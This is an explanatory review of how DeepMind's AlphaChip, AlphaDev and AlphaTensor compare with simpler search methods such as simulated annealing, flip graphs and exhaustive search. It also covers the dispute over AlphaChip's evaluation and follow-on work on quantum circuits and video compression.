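The main test in the *Nature* paper used five TPU blocks that were not in the training set. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 other blocks and fine-tuned it on each test block. They compared its layouts with the human design team's layouts for the previous TPU and with those from RePlAce, an academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other. Industrial software then placed the standard cells and evaluated all the layouts.

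The table shows the number of blocks on which AlphaChip did better, the same or worse. *Worst slack* is how late the slowest signal arrives, and *total slack* is the combined lateness of all late signals.

| Measure | Against humans (better / same / worse) | Against RePlAce (better / same / worse) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst slack | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Total slack | 2 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
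| Area | 4 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| Power | 3 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| Length of wire | 3 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 3 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Vertical congestion | 2 / 1 / 2 | 4 / 1 / 0 |

AlphaChip's clearest win over the human team was on block 2, where its layout used 16% less area and 12% less power. But it also had one of its clearest losses there, because its signals were late by a total of 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 in the human layout. Its slowest signal was 59 picoseconds late, compared with 75 in the human layout. If no signal was later than that, at least about 2,900 signals must have been late to reach the total of 170 nanoseconds.

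Many of the other differences are small. On block 1, AlphaChip needed 0.3% more wire than the human team, and on block 3 its area was 0.2% smaller. Where AlphaChip's layouts were more congested, the difference probably doesn't matter much, because the paper treats congestion of up to 1% as acceptable and AlphaChip's never went above 0.45%. So "comparable to humans" describes these results fairly, but "superior" fits only some blocks and measures.

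RePlAce did best on wire length. On block 5, it used 13% less wire than AlphaChip, and it took less than an hour on one ordinary processor, whereas AlphaChip used 16 graphics processors and 160 ordinary ones for up to six hours. But Mirhoseini and colleagues judged RePlAce's layouts of blocks 1, 2 and 3 unusable, because in each one signals arrived too late or the wiring was too crowded. Its layouts of the other two blocks were usable. They had shorter wires than AlphaChip's and used the same amount of power or less, but their timing was worse.

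The comparison wasn't perfectly even. The AlphaChip team gave RePlAce the same clusters of standard cells as AlphaChip and a density setting that improved its results, but did not turn on its timing optimization. The human team supplied its own measurements, possibly from a slightly different version of the industrial software. Five blocks are too few to say how often AlphaChip would do better on chips in general.

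Outsiders can't check these results directly, because the blocks are confidential. The paper identifies them only by number and shows a blurred picture of one TPU layout. It also reports tests on Ariane, whose design is public, but the scores from those tests are proxy costs.

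## Other search methods on the same problems

Researchers have tried simpler search methods on all three problems, and several matched or beat the original systems. In every comparison, something besides the search method also differs. AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaChip build a solution one piece at a time, while most of the methods below start with a complete solution and edit it, so they use different moves even where the encoding and the score are the same.

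### Random edits and exhaustive search for sorting programs

The closest comparison comes from AlphaDev's own designers. Mankowitz and colleagues based AlphaDev-S on stochastic superoptimization, a method that Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken published in 2013 for improving short assembly programs. AlphaDev-S keeps one program and changes it at random. An edit can add an instruction, swap two instructions, or replace all or part of one. AlphaDev-S then computes a cost, which it tries to lower:

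cost = √(number of misplaced items) + α × (number of instructions)

The setting α controls how much length matters. The team tried three ways of counting errors, and this square root worked best. It gives the largest reward for fixing the last error. Going from one misplaced item to none lowers the cost by 1, while going from four to three lowers it by 0.27. AlphaDev-S usually keeps edits that lower the cost and rejects the rest.

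AlphaDev-S used the same instructions, pruning rules and correctness tests as AlphaDev, and had at least as much computing power and time. But it can edit any line of a program, while AlphaDev can only add instructions to the end. Its search is guided only by the cost function, while AlphaDev also takes the contents of the registers and memory as input.

| System and starting point | Fixed sorts (3, 4 and 5 items) | Variable sorts (up to 3, 4 and 5 items) |
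| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaDev, empty program | 17, 28 and 42 instructions | Fastest program in each case |
| AlphaDev-S, empty program | No working sort | No working sort |
| AlphaDev-S, near-optimal program | Same lengths as AlphaDev, in less time | Slower programs than AlphaDev's |

Random editing probably fails when it starts from an empty program because useful first steps can make the program score worse. For example, a program with only the first of the two conditional moves in a swap can overwrite an item, so it may score worse, and AlphaDev-S would then reject the edit. AlphaDev's value network can learn to rate such a program highly because it is close to a good one.

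Mankowitz and colleagues also suggest that AlphaDev-S explores too narrowly. They drew a two-dimensional map of the programs each system tried for the largest variable sort. AlphaDev-S's programs fill a dense disc around its starting point, while AlphaDev's are more spread out. This fits the results, but it is weak evidence because maps of this type distort large distances.

AlphaDev tried at most 12 million programs on any of these tasks, while AlphaDev-S tried up to 31 trillion, about 2.6 million times as many. AlphaDev was much better at choosing what to try, but this ratio doesn't measure the difference in computation, because AlphaDev runs a neural network many times to choose one instruction, while AlphaDev-S makes random edits that take little computation. When AlphaDev-S started from a near-optimal program, it finished the fixed sorts sooner than AlphaDev, even though it tried far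 more programs for three and five items.

Starting from near-optimal code also helped AlphaDev-S a lot. If the team used the human sorting networks as the starting point, AlphaDev-S had to remove only one instruction for three items, none for four and four for five.

For variable sorts, AlphaDev and AlphaDev-S differed in what they optimized as well as in how they searched. AlphaDev-S could only minimize program length, and the team then timed all the correct programs it had produced and kept the fastest. But length is not a usable proxy for running time on lists of up to four or five items, so AlphaDev-S was often optimizing the wrong measure. AlphaDev could optimize for speed through its latency head, so its advantage may come more from that head's predictions than from the tree search. Giving AlphaDev-S the same latency head would separate the two effects.

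Exhaustive search is simpler still because it needs no guidance. Mankowitz and colleagues used it to check that no shorter three-item sort than theirs exists within their game. They had to rule out roughly 10^32 programs, which took more than three days even with rules for skipping hopeless ones, and they called the approach infeasible for four or more items. Ullrich and Hack later completed an exhaustive search for four items in their simplified game. The shortest possible program there, with instructions for loading and storing added, has 28 instructions, the same as AlphaDev's.

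Exhaustive searches can handle such numbers because many partial programs are interchangeable. If two partial programs leave the same values in every register and flag for every order of the inputs, any ending that works for one also works for the other, so the search has to continue only one.

For three and four items, a complete search could find everything that AlphaDev's tree search found. Both searches depended on a game with few instructions and a test that proves a program correct. The tree search arguably deserves more credit for the variable sorts and for finding working programs without a starting example.

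### Flip graphs for matrix multiplication

In December 2022, two months after the AlphaTensor paper, *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer) described a search that starts with a correct multiplication algorithm and repeatedly rewrites two of its multiplications at a time. The search uses no neural network or planning.

The school method for 2 × 2 matrices includes these two steps:

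a1 × b1, added to c1

a1 × b2, added to c2

Both multiply by a1. A *flip* replaces them with:

a1 × (b1 + b2), added to c1

a1 × b2, added to c2 and subtracted from c1

Now c1 receives a1b1 + a1b2 − a1b2, which is a1b1 as before, and c2 still receives a1b2. The algorithm remains correct and uses the same number of multiplications. A program can apply this flip to any two steps that share a factor. Kauers and Moosbauer proved that, modulo 2, this is the only way to change exactly two steps of an algorithm with no immediate saving available.

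The saving comes from a *reduction*. Suppose that, after many flips, an algorithm computes a1b1, a1b2 and a1(b1 + b2). The third product is the sum of the first two, so the program can replace it with that sum.

A *flip graph* has a point for every correct algorithm and a line for every flip or reduction. For 2 × 2 matrices modulo 2, Kauers and Moosbauer mapped the whole region around the school method, treating algorithms that differ only by a symmetry as the same. It contains 272 algorithms and 1,183 connections, only seven of which are reductions. Strassen's method is seven flips and one reduction away from the school method.

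The graphs for larger matrices are too big to map, so the program walks at random and takes any reduction it finds. For 3 × 3 matrices, more than 95% of walks of up to 10 million steps got from 27 multiplications to 23, the best known count, and none reached 22. A walk ten times as long takes minutes and needs almost no memory. For larger sizes, the program collects 20,000 algorithms with the same number of multiplications, then starts walks from random members of this pool until it has 20,000 algorithms with one multiplication fewer.

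The table shows how this compared with the best counts known after AlphaTensor.

| Problem | Arithmetic | Best known after AlphaTensor | Flip graph, December 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 4 times 4 × 5 | Ordinary | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 | Ordinary | 63 | 62 |
| 4 × 4 times 4 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 × 5 times 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 76 | 76 |
| 5 × 5 | Ordinary | 98 | 97 |
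| 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 | 95 |

Random walks that start from the school method can thus also reach AlphaTensor's best-known result, 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices modulo 2. Kauers and Moosbauer found more than 100,000 such algorithms. For 5 × 5 matrices (last row), their walks from the school method got no lower than 97, but walks from AlphaTensor's 96-multiplication algorithm reached 95 within seconds. AlphaTensor had found a useful part of the graph that the walks from the school method had missed.

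Like AlphaTensor, flip graph methods represent an algorithm as a sum of rank-one tensors and score it by its number of multiplications, but their moves are different. Every point in a flip graph is already a correct algorithm, whereas random play in TensorGame almost never reaches the zero tensor and so almost never produces one. A flip graph also offers far fewer moves to choose from, because a flip requires two rank-one tensors with a common factor.

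This suggests that much of TensorGame's difficulty comes from its moves, and that with better moves the problem needs hardly any planning. It doesn't test how well tree search plays TensorGame.

Laderman's 23-step algorithm for 3 × 3 matrices has no flips, so a walk cannot continue from it. Walks that started from the school method also missed some of the 17,000 algorithms of that length that researchers had found with SAT solvers.

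Later work has mostly improved the starting points and the ways of escaping dead ends. In 2024, Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima lowered the number of multiplications needed for 5 × 5 matrices modulo 2 to 94. They began with 2 × 2 matrices, enlarged the best algorithms by one row or column at a time, and occasionally let a walk add a multiplication to escape a dead end. In 2025, Moosbauer and Poole used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to lower the counts further for 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 matrices.

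In *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, Kauers and Wood (2025) connected the flip graphs for different matrix sizes and had improved the multiplication counts for about thirty sizes by October 2025. The count for a 5 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix fell from 116 to 110. Their list doesn't include 4 × 4 matrices, for which AlphaTensor's count of 47 had not been improved.

A search can't simply start from the algorithm with the fewest multiplications, as one of their examples shows. For a 3 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 6 matrix, they built some starting algorithms by adding a column to a smaller problem. These had 58 multiplications, and the walks reduced them to 56, which equaled the record. Other starting algorithms, made by joining two half-size problems, had 60 multiplications, and the walks reduced those to 54.

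Flip-graph searches also avoid AlphaTensor's fixed list of coefficients. They normally work modulo 2, where the only coefficients are 0 and 1, and then try to extend the result to ordinary arithmetic with *Hensel lifting*. Each round of lifting solves a set of linear equations to find corrections that make the algorithm valid modulo 4, then modulo 8, and so on. After enough rounds, a program can usually find matching whole-number or fractional coefficients. If the equations have no solution at some round, the algorithm can't be extended further.

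None of Kauers and Moosbauer's 47-step algorithms could be extended even to arithmetic modulo 4, which agrees with what AlphaTensor's designers found for theirs. In other cases, lifting produces coefficients that nobody would have included in a preset list of allowed values. For example, Kauers and Wood found an algorithm for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 8 matrix with coefficients whose denominators have twelve different prime factors.

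However, a search that starts modulo 2 can't find algorithms that use 1/2, because 1/2 doesn't exist modulo 2. One such algorithm is the 48-step method for 4 × 4 matrices that AlphaEvolve found in 2025. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic later removed its complex numbers but not the halves. Kauers and Wood searched modulo 3 and modulo 5, where 1/2 does exist, and matched some records without beating any.

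### Simulated annealing for chip placement

The *Nature* paper on AlphaChip reported that it outperformed simulated annealing, but how well annealing performs depends on its moves and settings. Bae, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues at Google claimed in an unpublished 2022 study, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, that a well-built annealer beat AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues built an annealer from that study's description for their 2023 assessment and improved it for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

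The annealer starts with a complete layout, with the macros either in a spiral around the edge or packed from one corner. It then swaps, shifts, moves, shuffles or mirrors macros at random. It keeps every change that lowers the proxy cost. By the standard annealing rule, it keeps a change that raises the cost by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

where T, the *temperature*, falls during the run. At the starting temperature of 0.005, a change that raises the cost by 0.005 survives 37% of the time. Once the temperature has fallen to 0.001, it survives less than 1% of the time. Eighty copies of the annealer run at once. Nine times per run, the program replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

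The annealer uses the same grid, standard-cell clusters and proxy cost as AlphaChip, so this comparison keeps more of the original game than flip graphs do. The annealer has a small advantage because it can mirror macros. Its spiral starting layout also builds in the human knowledge that macros often belong near the edge, which AlphaChip had to learn from training.

Cheng and colleagues tested three open-source designs in each of three generations of chip manufacturing technology, which are labeled 45, 12 and 7 nanometers (nm) from oldest to newest. Annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine cases. A version of AlphaChip had the best in the other three, all on MemPoolGroup, the largest design, with 324 macros. The team kept annealing runs under 12 hours, which allowed only 4,500 rounds on MemPoolGroup, compared with 18,000 on the much smaller Ariane. More time might have changed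 the MemPoolGroup results.

Some of the margins are too small to be meaningful. On Ariane at 12 nm, annealing won by 0.692 to 0.695, but ten annealing runs on the 7 nm version that differed only in their random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.010. On the 7 nm version, annealing averaged 0.926 over its ten runs, while AlphaChip trained from scratch averaged 0.949 over nine. This difference is clearer, but the comparison doesn't involve the pre-trained weights.

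After full routing, annealing's layouts had shorter wires than those of fine-tuned AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. Fine-tuned AlphaChip had better timing, measured as total lateness over all late signals, in six of the nine cases according to the assessment's text, but in five according to its main results table. Neither count is strong evidence of which method is better, because total lateness varies widely between runs. For AlphaChip trained from scratch on Ariane, it ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

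The next table gives the results for BlackParrot at 45 nm. RePlAce is the academic program from the *Nature* comparison, and the commercial placer comes from Cadence, a design-software company. In the assessment's computing times, one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary processors.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (m) | Total lateness (ns) | Processor-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
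| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.31 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.64 |

AlphaChip used 24 times as much computing as annealing in this comparison. At the cloud prices in the assessment, its 64-hour run would cost about $2,100 and the 11-hour annealing run about $36. These figures don't include the pre-training Google had already done.

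Annealing uses no neural network and no training on other chips, yet it usually reaches a similar or lower proxy cost. Much of AlphaChip's success at lowering that cost must therefore come from the grid, the clusters and the fast-to-compute score, which both methods share. Learning can still help, since AlphaChip did better than annealing on MemPoolGroup.

RePlAce and the commercial placer don't work by minimizing the proxy cost. On BlackParrot, both scored worse on it but produced shorter wires and better timing. The commercial placer had the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases. On these designs, changing how the problem was set up helped more than changing the search method.

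### The dispute over AlphaChip

Goldie and colleagues published their objections to the 2023 assessment in November 2024. Cheng and colleagues designed much of the update to answer them.

| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released weights, plus some of its own |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
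| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Training on each design | Up to 6 hours of fine-tuning | 200 iterations | 400 iterations |
| Technology | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Goldie and colleagues' main argument concerns pre-training. They argue that testing AlphaChip without it is like testing a version of AlphaGo that has never seen a game of Go. The updated results partly support them. On BlackParrot and MemPoolGroup, starting from Google's weights gave a proxy cost 8 to 15% lower than training from scratch in the cases where training from scratch converged. On MemPoolGroup at 7 nm, it never did. So the 2023 assessment understated what AlphaChip could do on large designs, but the six-to-three result for annealing already includes the version with Google's weights.

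The objection about computing resources is harder to judge because both sides rely on the same 2022 paper, *Scalability and Generalization of Circuit Training for Chip Floorplanning*, by Yue, Songhori and other Google researchers. Goldie and colleagues cite its finding that more graphics processors gave better final layouts. Cheng and colleagues reply that eight processors was the most used in that experiment and the paper's recommended setup, and that extra programs for collecting experience only save time.

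Cheng and colleagues' AlphaChip runs can be compared directly with Google's on one design, a 7 nm version of Ariane that Google published with its own training results. Google's best result corresponds to a proxy cost of 0.787. Cheng and colleagues got lower costs, 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with Google's weights, so their AlphaChip runs don't seem to have lacked resources. Their annealer got a lower cost than any of these runs, at 0.750.

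Goldie and colleagues also point out that the 2023 runs stopped too early. Training curves were available for four of that study's six main test cases. Two were still improving at the end, and the other two had gone wrong partway through. The update doubled the training length and repeated failed runs on the larger designs up to two more times. Even so, one run could converge and another fail with the same machine, design and random seed, whereas annealing always gives the same layout for a given seed.

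Goldie and colleagues say that wiring becomes crowded sooner on modern chips, so older designs need different weights for congestion and density in the reward. The update added 7 nm versions of all three designs, using a design kit made for academic research, and joined copies of Google's Ariane into larger test cases. On the largest, with 532 macros, annealing reached 0.693 in 10 hours, while fine-tuned AlphaChip reached 0.707 in 189 hours. Annealing's estimated wire length was also 12% shorter. Google's file lacks the information needed to calculate timing or power, so it's impossible to tell from these tests which layout would make the better chip.

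The update kept congestion and density weights at 0.5 for every technology, so the objection about weights still applies to its 45 and 12 nm results. The objection matters less for proxy cost, which both methods were trying to lower, than for wires and timing.

Goldie and colleagues said the comparison with commercial software was unfair because the product came out years after their method. Cheng and colleagues replied that the product had been available since 2019. On Ariane at 7 nm, the 2019 version produced a layout with 13% less wire than fine-tuned AlphaChip's, but the total lateness of its signals was greater.

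Google has contrary evidence from a blind comparison in May 2020. Its engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had produced each one. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Goldie and colleagues say software licenses prevent them from publishing the comparison in detail. The blinding makes this study more convincing than an unblinded internal test, but nobody outside Google can examine the layouts or check how the engineers set up the commercial tools.

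Igor Markov's critique adds little new evidence, because it compares the *Nature* paper with *Stronger Baselines* and the 2023 assessment but reports no new experiments. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-authored *Stronger Baselines* without disclosing it, and that a Google committee found that study's data didn't support its conclusions. They also deny his allegations of misconduct. *Nature* investigated their paper and published an addendum in September 2024, which they describe as upholding their work. Such an investigation can determine whether a paper needs correcting, but it doesn't test AlphaChip against the improved annealer.

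Each side also accuses the other of withholding material. Goldie and colleagues call their release fully open-source, although it includes two functions only as compiled programs that users can't read. They say they asked more than ten times for the 45 nm netlists from the 2023 assessment and never got them. Cheng and colleagues have since published their data and scripts. They maintain that the full data and code behind the *Nature* paper were still unavailable as of November 2025.

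The missing data matters most for pre-training. Google's weights were trained on confidential TPU blocks, so outsiders can't repeat that training. Cheng and colleagues instead followed Google's published procedure using flipped and shifted versions of their own designs. For Ariane, the resulting weights did worse than Google's in all three technologies. For MemPoolGroup at 45 nm, pre-training converged with three or four versions but not with five or seven. Cheng and colleagues can't tell whether the procedure is at fault or needs more varied chips and more computing power than they had.

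AlphaChip may also do better on TPU blocks than on open-source processors, since its weights were trained on TPU blocks. Google could test this by running the improved annealer on the five blocks in the *Nature* paper and scoring its layouts and AlphaChip's with the same industrial software.

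## The same search method given a new game or a new score

Researchers have also kept AlphaZero's kind of tree search but given it a different score, matrix size or task. Each time, they had to train the networks for the new problem, and they usually had to redesign something else too.

### Rewarding speed instead of a low count

The smallest change was to AlphaTensor's score. Fawzi and colleagues kept the reward for finding algorithms that use few multiplications and added one for algorithms that run fast on a particular processor. They did this for Nvidia's V100 graphics processor and Google's TPU v2, both common in machine learning. The task was to multiply two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, each cut into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks. AlphaTensor decided how to combine the blocks, and existing software multiplied them.

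A game that cleared the board now earned a bonus of

5 × (baseline's running time / new algorithm's running time − 0.8)

where the baseline is Strassen's method applied twice. An algorithm as fast as the baseline gets 1 point. To get 2 points, it has to take about 17% less time. Since each multiplication still costs a point, a modest gain in speed is worth less than saving one multiplication, and the bonus mostly helps to choose between algorithms with the same count. The team turned it on only late in training, once AlphaTensor was finding algorithms with few enough multiplications.

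Timing was noisy because graphics processors change their clock speed as they run. In repeated tests, one algorithm's measured advantage over the baseline ranged from 4% to 11.6%. Fawzi and colleagues reduced the noise by timing the baseline next to each new algorithm on the same machine, and timed the most promising algorithms on up to 17 machines.

The *Nature* paper describes the game as otherwise unchanged, and the moves were the same, but the network needed more information. Two algorithms can leave the same tensor on the board and still run at different speeds, so the team gave the network every earlier move instead of only the last few. They also added two outputs that predict the bonus, much as AlphaDev's latency head predicts running time.

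The table shows speed-ups over the standard method on a TPU v2, for one algorithm tuned to matrices of size 8,192 and another tuned to size 16,384.

| Matrix size | Strassen applied twice | AlphaTensor, tuned for 8,192 | AlphaTensor, tuned for 16,384 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,192 | 6.6% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| 12,288 | 8.9% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 16,384 | 7.2% | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| 20,480 | 8.4% | 13.9% | 15.8% |

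Both algorithms were faster than Strassen's at every size, and each was faster than the other at the size it was tuned for. On the V100, Strassen's method was about 4% faster than the standard one, and AlphaTensor's was faster still. These timings exclude splitting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the result. The team argues that custom code could make these steps take almost no time.

AlphaTensor's fast algorithms need as many multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions, so someone counting operations would have rejected them. They are faster because the compiler, the software that turns the algorithm into processor instructions, can merge many of the additions with other operations. AlphaTensor had no information about the compiler or the processors beyond the timings, which reflected both. An algorithm tuned for one processor did less well on the other,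 so finding a good algorithm for a new processor would require running the search again with timings from that processor.

### Other matrix sizes and other tensors

AlphaTensor's best-known result came from training on many matrix sizes at once. Fawzi and colleagues padded smaller tensors with zeros so that one network could handle every size, and picked a size at random for each game. In arithmetic modulo 2, a network trained on every size up to 5 × 5 found the 47-step algorithm for 4 × 4 matrices, while one trained only on 4 × 4 matrices found none shorter than 49 steps.

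To see what had carried over, the team trained a new network from scratch, reusing no weights, and added solutions for two smaller problems to its practice examples: multiplying a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 4 matrix, and a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 4 matrix. The new network found 47-step algorithms very quickly. It did not do so when the team supplied solutions to only one of the two problems. So solutions to smaller problems can help with a larger one, at least in the single training run the team analyzed.

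Tensors can describe many operations besides matrix multiplication, such as multiplying a vector by a *skew-symmetric* matrix, in which every entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. AlphaTensor solved small cases of this problem, and the researchers noticed a pattern in its solutions, extended it to every size and proved it correct. Their method takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications for a matrix of width n, or 54 when n is 10. The best earlier methods needed about n², roughly twice as many for large matrices.

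Other tensors required much more redesign. One test used arithmetic modulo 17, where 16 and 1 are both one step from 0. A network that treats them as ordinary numbers won't capture this. Fawzi and colleagues therefore gave the network every multiple of each entry, split each move into three smaller ones, and added penalties to discourage different ways of writing the same solution. AlphaTensor then rediscovered the Fourier transform, a standard tool for such problems, as the best way to combine two lists of 2, 4 or 8 numbers.

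The team also had AlphaTensor look for a tensor's *border rank*, the smallest number of simple tensors whose sum can get as close to it as one likes. This required polynomial coefficients and a new rule for ending the game. AlphaTensor found the known answer for all three tensors they tried. The Fourier and border-rank tests show that people can adapt the system to unfamiliar arithmetic, but the researchers already knew the right answers and could use them to check whether a redesign had worked.

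### Other programs for AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues kept most of AlphaZero's training settings for AlphaDev and replaced mainly the neural networks. They then tried AlphaDev on decoding numbers in the *VarInt* format, a task unrelated to sorting. Google's Protocol Buffers, a widely used way of storing and sending data, uses this format so that small numbers take up fewer bytes.

The first bit of each VarInt byte is 1 if another byte follows. The other seven bits contain part of the number, with the lowest seven bits in the first byte. The number 300 becomes 10101100 00000010. A decoder drops the first bit of each byte, which leaves 44 and 2, and computes 44 + 2 × 128 = 300.

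A typical decoder uses one instruction to check the eighth bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev found that a single addition does both. The first byte in the example is 172 when read as an ordinary number. Adding −128 clears the bit, leaving 44, and the processor's flag records whether the bit had been set. This game must have included addition, which the sorting games lacked.

AlphaDev's shortest decoder has 27 instructions, while the human version has 31. In a separate test that rewarded speed, its decoder ran in about a third of the human version's time, partly because it has no jumps. Mankowitz and colleagues report this advantage for decoding one value at a time.

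AlphaDev's search also worked on VarInt decoding, and the resulting decoder was tested on 80 inputs that cover common uses. Unlike the tests for fixed sorts, these can't prove a program correct, because a VarInt of up to five bytes can encode billions of numbers.

The team also gave AlphaDev a problem from a programming competition. AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that ran in 12% less time than a 13-instruction human solution. The longer program was faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

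Hashing would need a different kind of score. A sorted list is either right or wrong, but a hash function is better the less often it gives two pieces of data the same code, which is called a *collision*. The *Nature* paper suggests that AlphaDev could, in theory, minimize collisions and running time together. The score would have to come from sample data, so a function could avoid collisions on the sample and still produce many on other data. The paper gives no results for the hashing routine that DeepMind announced.

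### Quantum circuits

A quantum computer works on *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits, by applying basic operations called gates. One of these, the T gate, takes especially large resources on machines that correct their own errors. Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, estimate that it needs about 100 times the resources of a common two-qubit gate. They built AlphaTensor-Quantum to rewrite circuits with fewer T gates.

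Earlier researchers had found that a tensor of 0s and 1s can represent the part of a quantum circuit that takes the most resources to run. Each T gate corresponds to one simple tensor, so splitting this tensor into fewer simple ones gives a circuit with fewer T gates. The problem is close to AlphaTensor's original game, but the three lists in each move must be identical, so the player chooses only one. With 30 qubits, this reduces the number of possible moves from about 10^27 to about a billion.

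The team kept AlphaTensor's search but designed a new network that uses the tensor's symmetry. For 30 qubits, the new network ran about four times as fast as AlphaTensor's and used a third of the memory.

Ruiz and colleagues also changed the score to allow for *gadgets*, tricks that use spare qubits to do the work of several T gates with fewer resources. One pattern of seven moves takes only the resources of two T gates, so the first six moves lose a point each and the seventh earns 4, for a total of −2. The researchers also put gadget patterns into about 90% of the system's 5 million practice problems, which gave it plenty of examples, although they say it gets information about gadgets only through the reward.

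The table shows the number of T gates in four of the test circuits, or the equivalent number where gadgets are used. The last three were too large for the network once converted to tensors, so the team split them into parts and optimized each separately.

| Circuit | Best earlier method, no gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, no gadgets | Original circuit, with gadgets | AlphaTensor-Quantum, with gadgets |
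| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finite-field multiplication (10 bits) | 350 | 196 | 200 | 92 |
| Hamming15 (high) | 787 | 773 | 702 | 440 |
| QCLA-Adder10 | 116 | 135 | 68 | 94 |
| Grover5 | 44 | 152 | 96 | 66 |

Without gadgets, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched or beat the best earlier method on every circuit that the team did not have to split. On the seven that they did split, it did better on two, tied on one and did worse on four. Ruiz and colleagues think the splitting probably caused the worse results. This is plausible because a search that handles one part at a time can't find savings that span two parts, but they didn't test the explanation separately.

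The best results were for multiplication in finite fields, an operation used in cryptography. The resources needed by the standard circuit grow as m², where m is the number of bits. Those needed by AlphaTensor-Quantum's circuits grow roughly as m^1.58, as in Karatsuba's method, a shortcut for multiplication on ordinary computers. These circuits were hard to optimize, so the team built part of the strategy into the game for them. Whenever the system played three suitable moves, the program automatically added the four that would complete a gadget.

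Ruiz and colleagues also trained separate weights for each family of circuits, with an average of 3,600 copies of the system playing at once.

### An attempt to reproduce the quantum results

Zen, Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Reusability Report*, tested how well AlphaTensor-Quantum works outside Google. They combined the released part of its code with a public tree-search library because the code for AlphaZero and AlphaTensor isn't available. Each run used one graphics processor and 80 simulations per move, compared with 800 simulations in the original.

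Zen and colleagues matched the published results for three small circuits without gadgets, but for only one of the three with gadgets. The other two each needed the equivalent of 12 T gates, compared with the 4 reported by Ruiz and colleagues. Doubling the number of simulations and the amount of data in each training step reduced the counts to 8 and 10. This suggests that the gap comes more from computing power and settings than from a flaw in the method. The original system had also trained on related circuits, which Zen and colleagues didn't have.

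They then trained one network on random circuits of five to eight qubits to see if it could handle new circuits without retraining. The network took about 20 seconds per circuit. On average, its circuits had fewer T gates than those from conventional software for five and six qubits, but more for eight, where it beat the software on only about 23% of circuits. The conventional software is also much faster, needing about 0.06 seconds even for a 15-qubit circuit.

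Still, this one network did better on average than four networks that each specialized in one circuit size. AlphaTensor-Quantum's weights were therefore narrow at least partly because of how the original team trained them. A version trained only on artificial practice problems matched the published results for all three small circuits, with and without gadgets, though none of those circuits were in its training data. Versions that also learned from their own games did worse on these circuits with gadgets, even though combining the two kinds of training worked best on random circuits.

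### Video compression

Video compression is further from board games. A program that compresses a video has to choose how much detail to keep in each frame. If it uses too much of a fixed data limit on a quiet opening scene, too little may be left for fast action later. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these choices for VP9, a video format used by streaming services.

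For each frame, MuZero chooses a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the encoder compresses it. MuZero observes statistics about the whole video, the size and quality of the frames already compressed, and the target size. The search runs 200 simulations per frame, or 30,000 for a clip of 150 frames. Compressing real frames for each simulation would be very slow, so MuZero plans with its learned model instead.

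The researchers first subtracted a penalty from the quality score when a video exceeded its target size, and adjusted the penalty during training. This version was difficult to train and didn't find reasonable solutions. No single penalty suits every video, because some are much harder to compress than others.

They replaced the penalty with *self-competition*, which scores each of MuZero's attempts against the average of its earlier ones at the same video and target size. Suppose the target is 500 kilobits per second and earlier attempts averaged 490. A new attempt at 495 wins a point if its picture quality is better than the earlier average. An attempt at 510 loses a point however good it looks. If the earlier average had been 520, the attempt at 510 would win a point for being closer to the target. The score therefore adjusts to how difficult each video is.

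With this change, MuZero's videos needed an average of 6.28% less data than those from the standard VP9 software at the same measured quality, in a test on 3,062 five-second YouTube clips. They also kept to the target size more reliably. The search had already handled many new positions in chess and Go, and here it also worked with a score that its designers had to invent for the task. The failed version used the same search, so the search alone was not enough.

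### What carried over

The next table separates what each project reused from what people changed.

| Project | Search algorithm | Learned weights | Network | Game and score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaTensor for speed | AlphaTensor's | Trained with the new score | One more input and two more outputs | Same moves, with timing added to the score |
| AlphaDev for VarInt | AlphaDev's | Trained on decoding | Apparently the same | New test inputs and at least one new instruction |
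| AlphaTensor-Quantum | AlphaTensor's | Trained for each circuit family | New design | One list per move, with rewards for gadgets |
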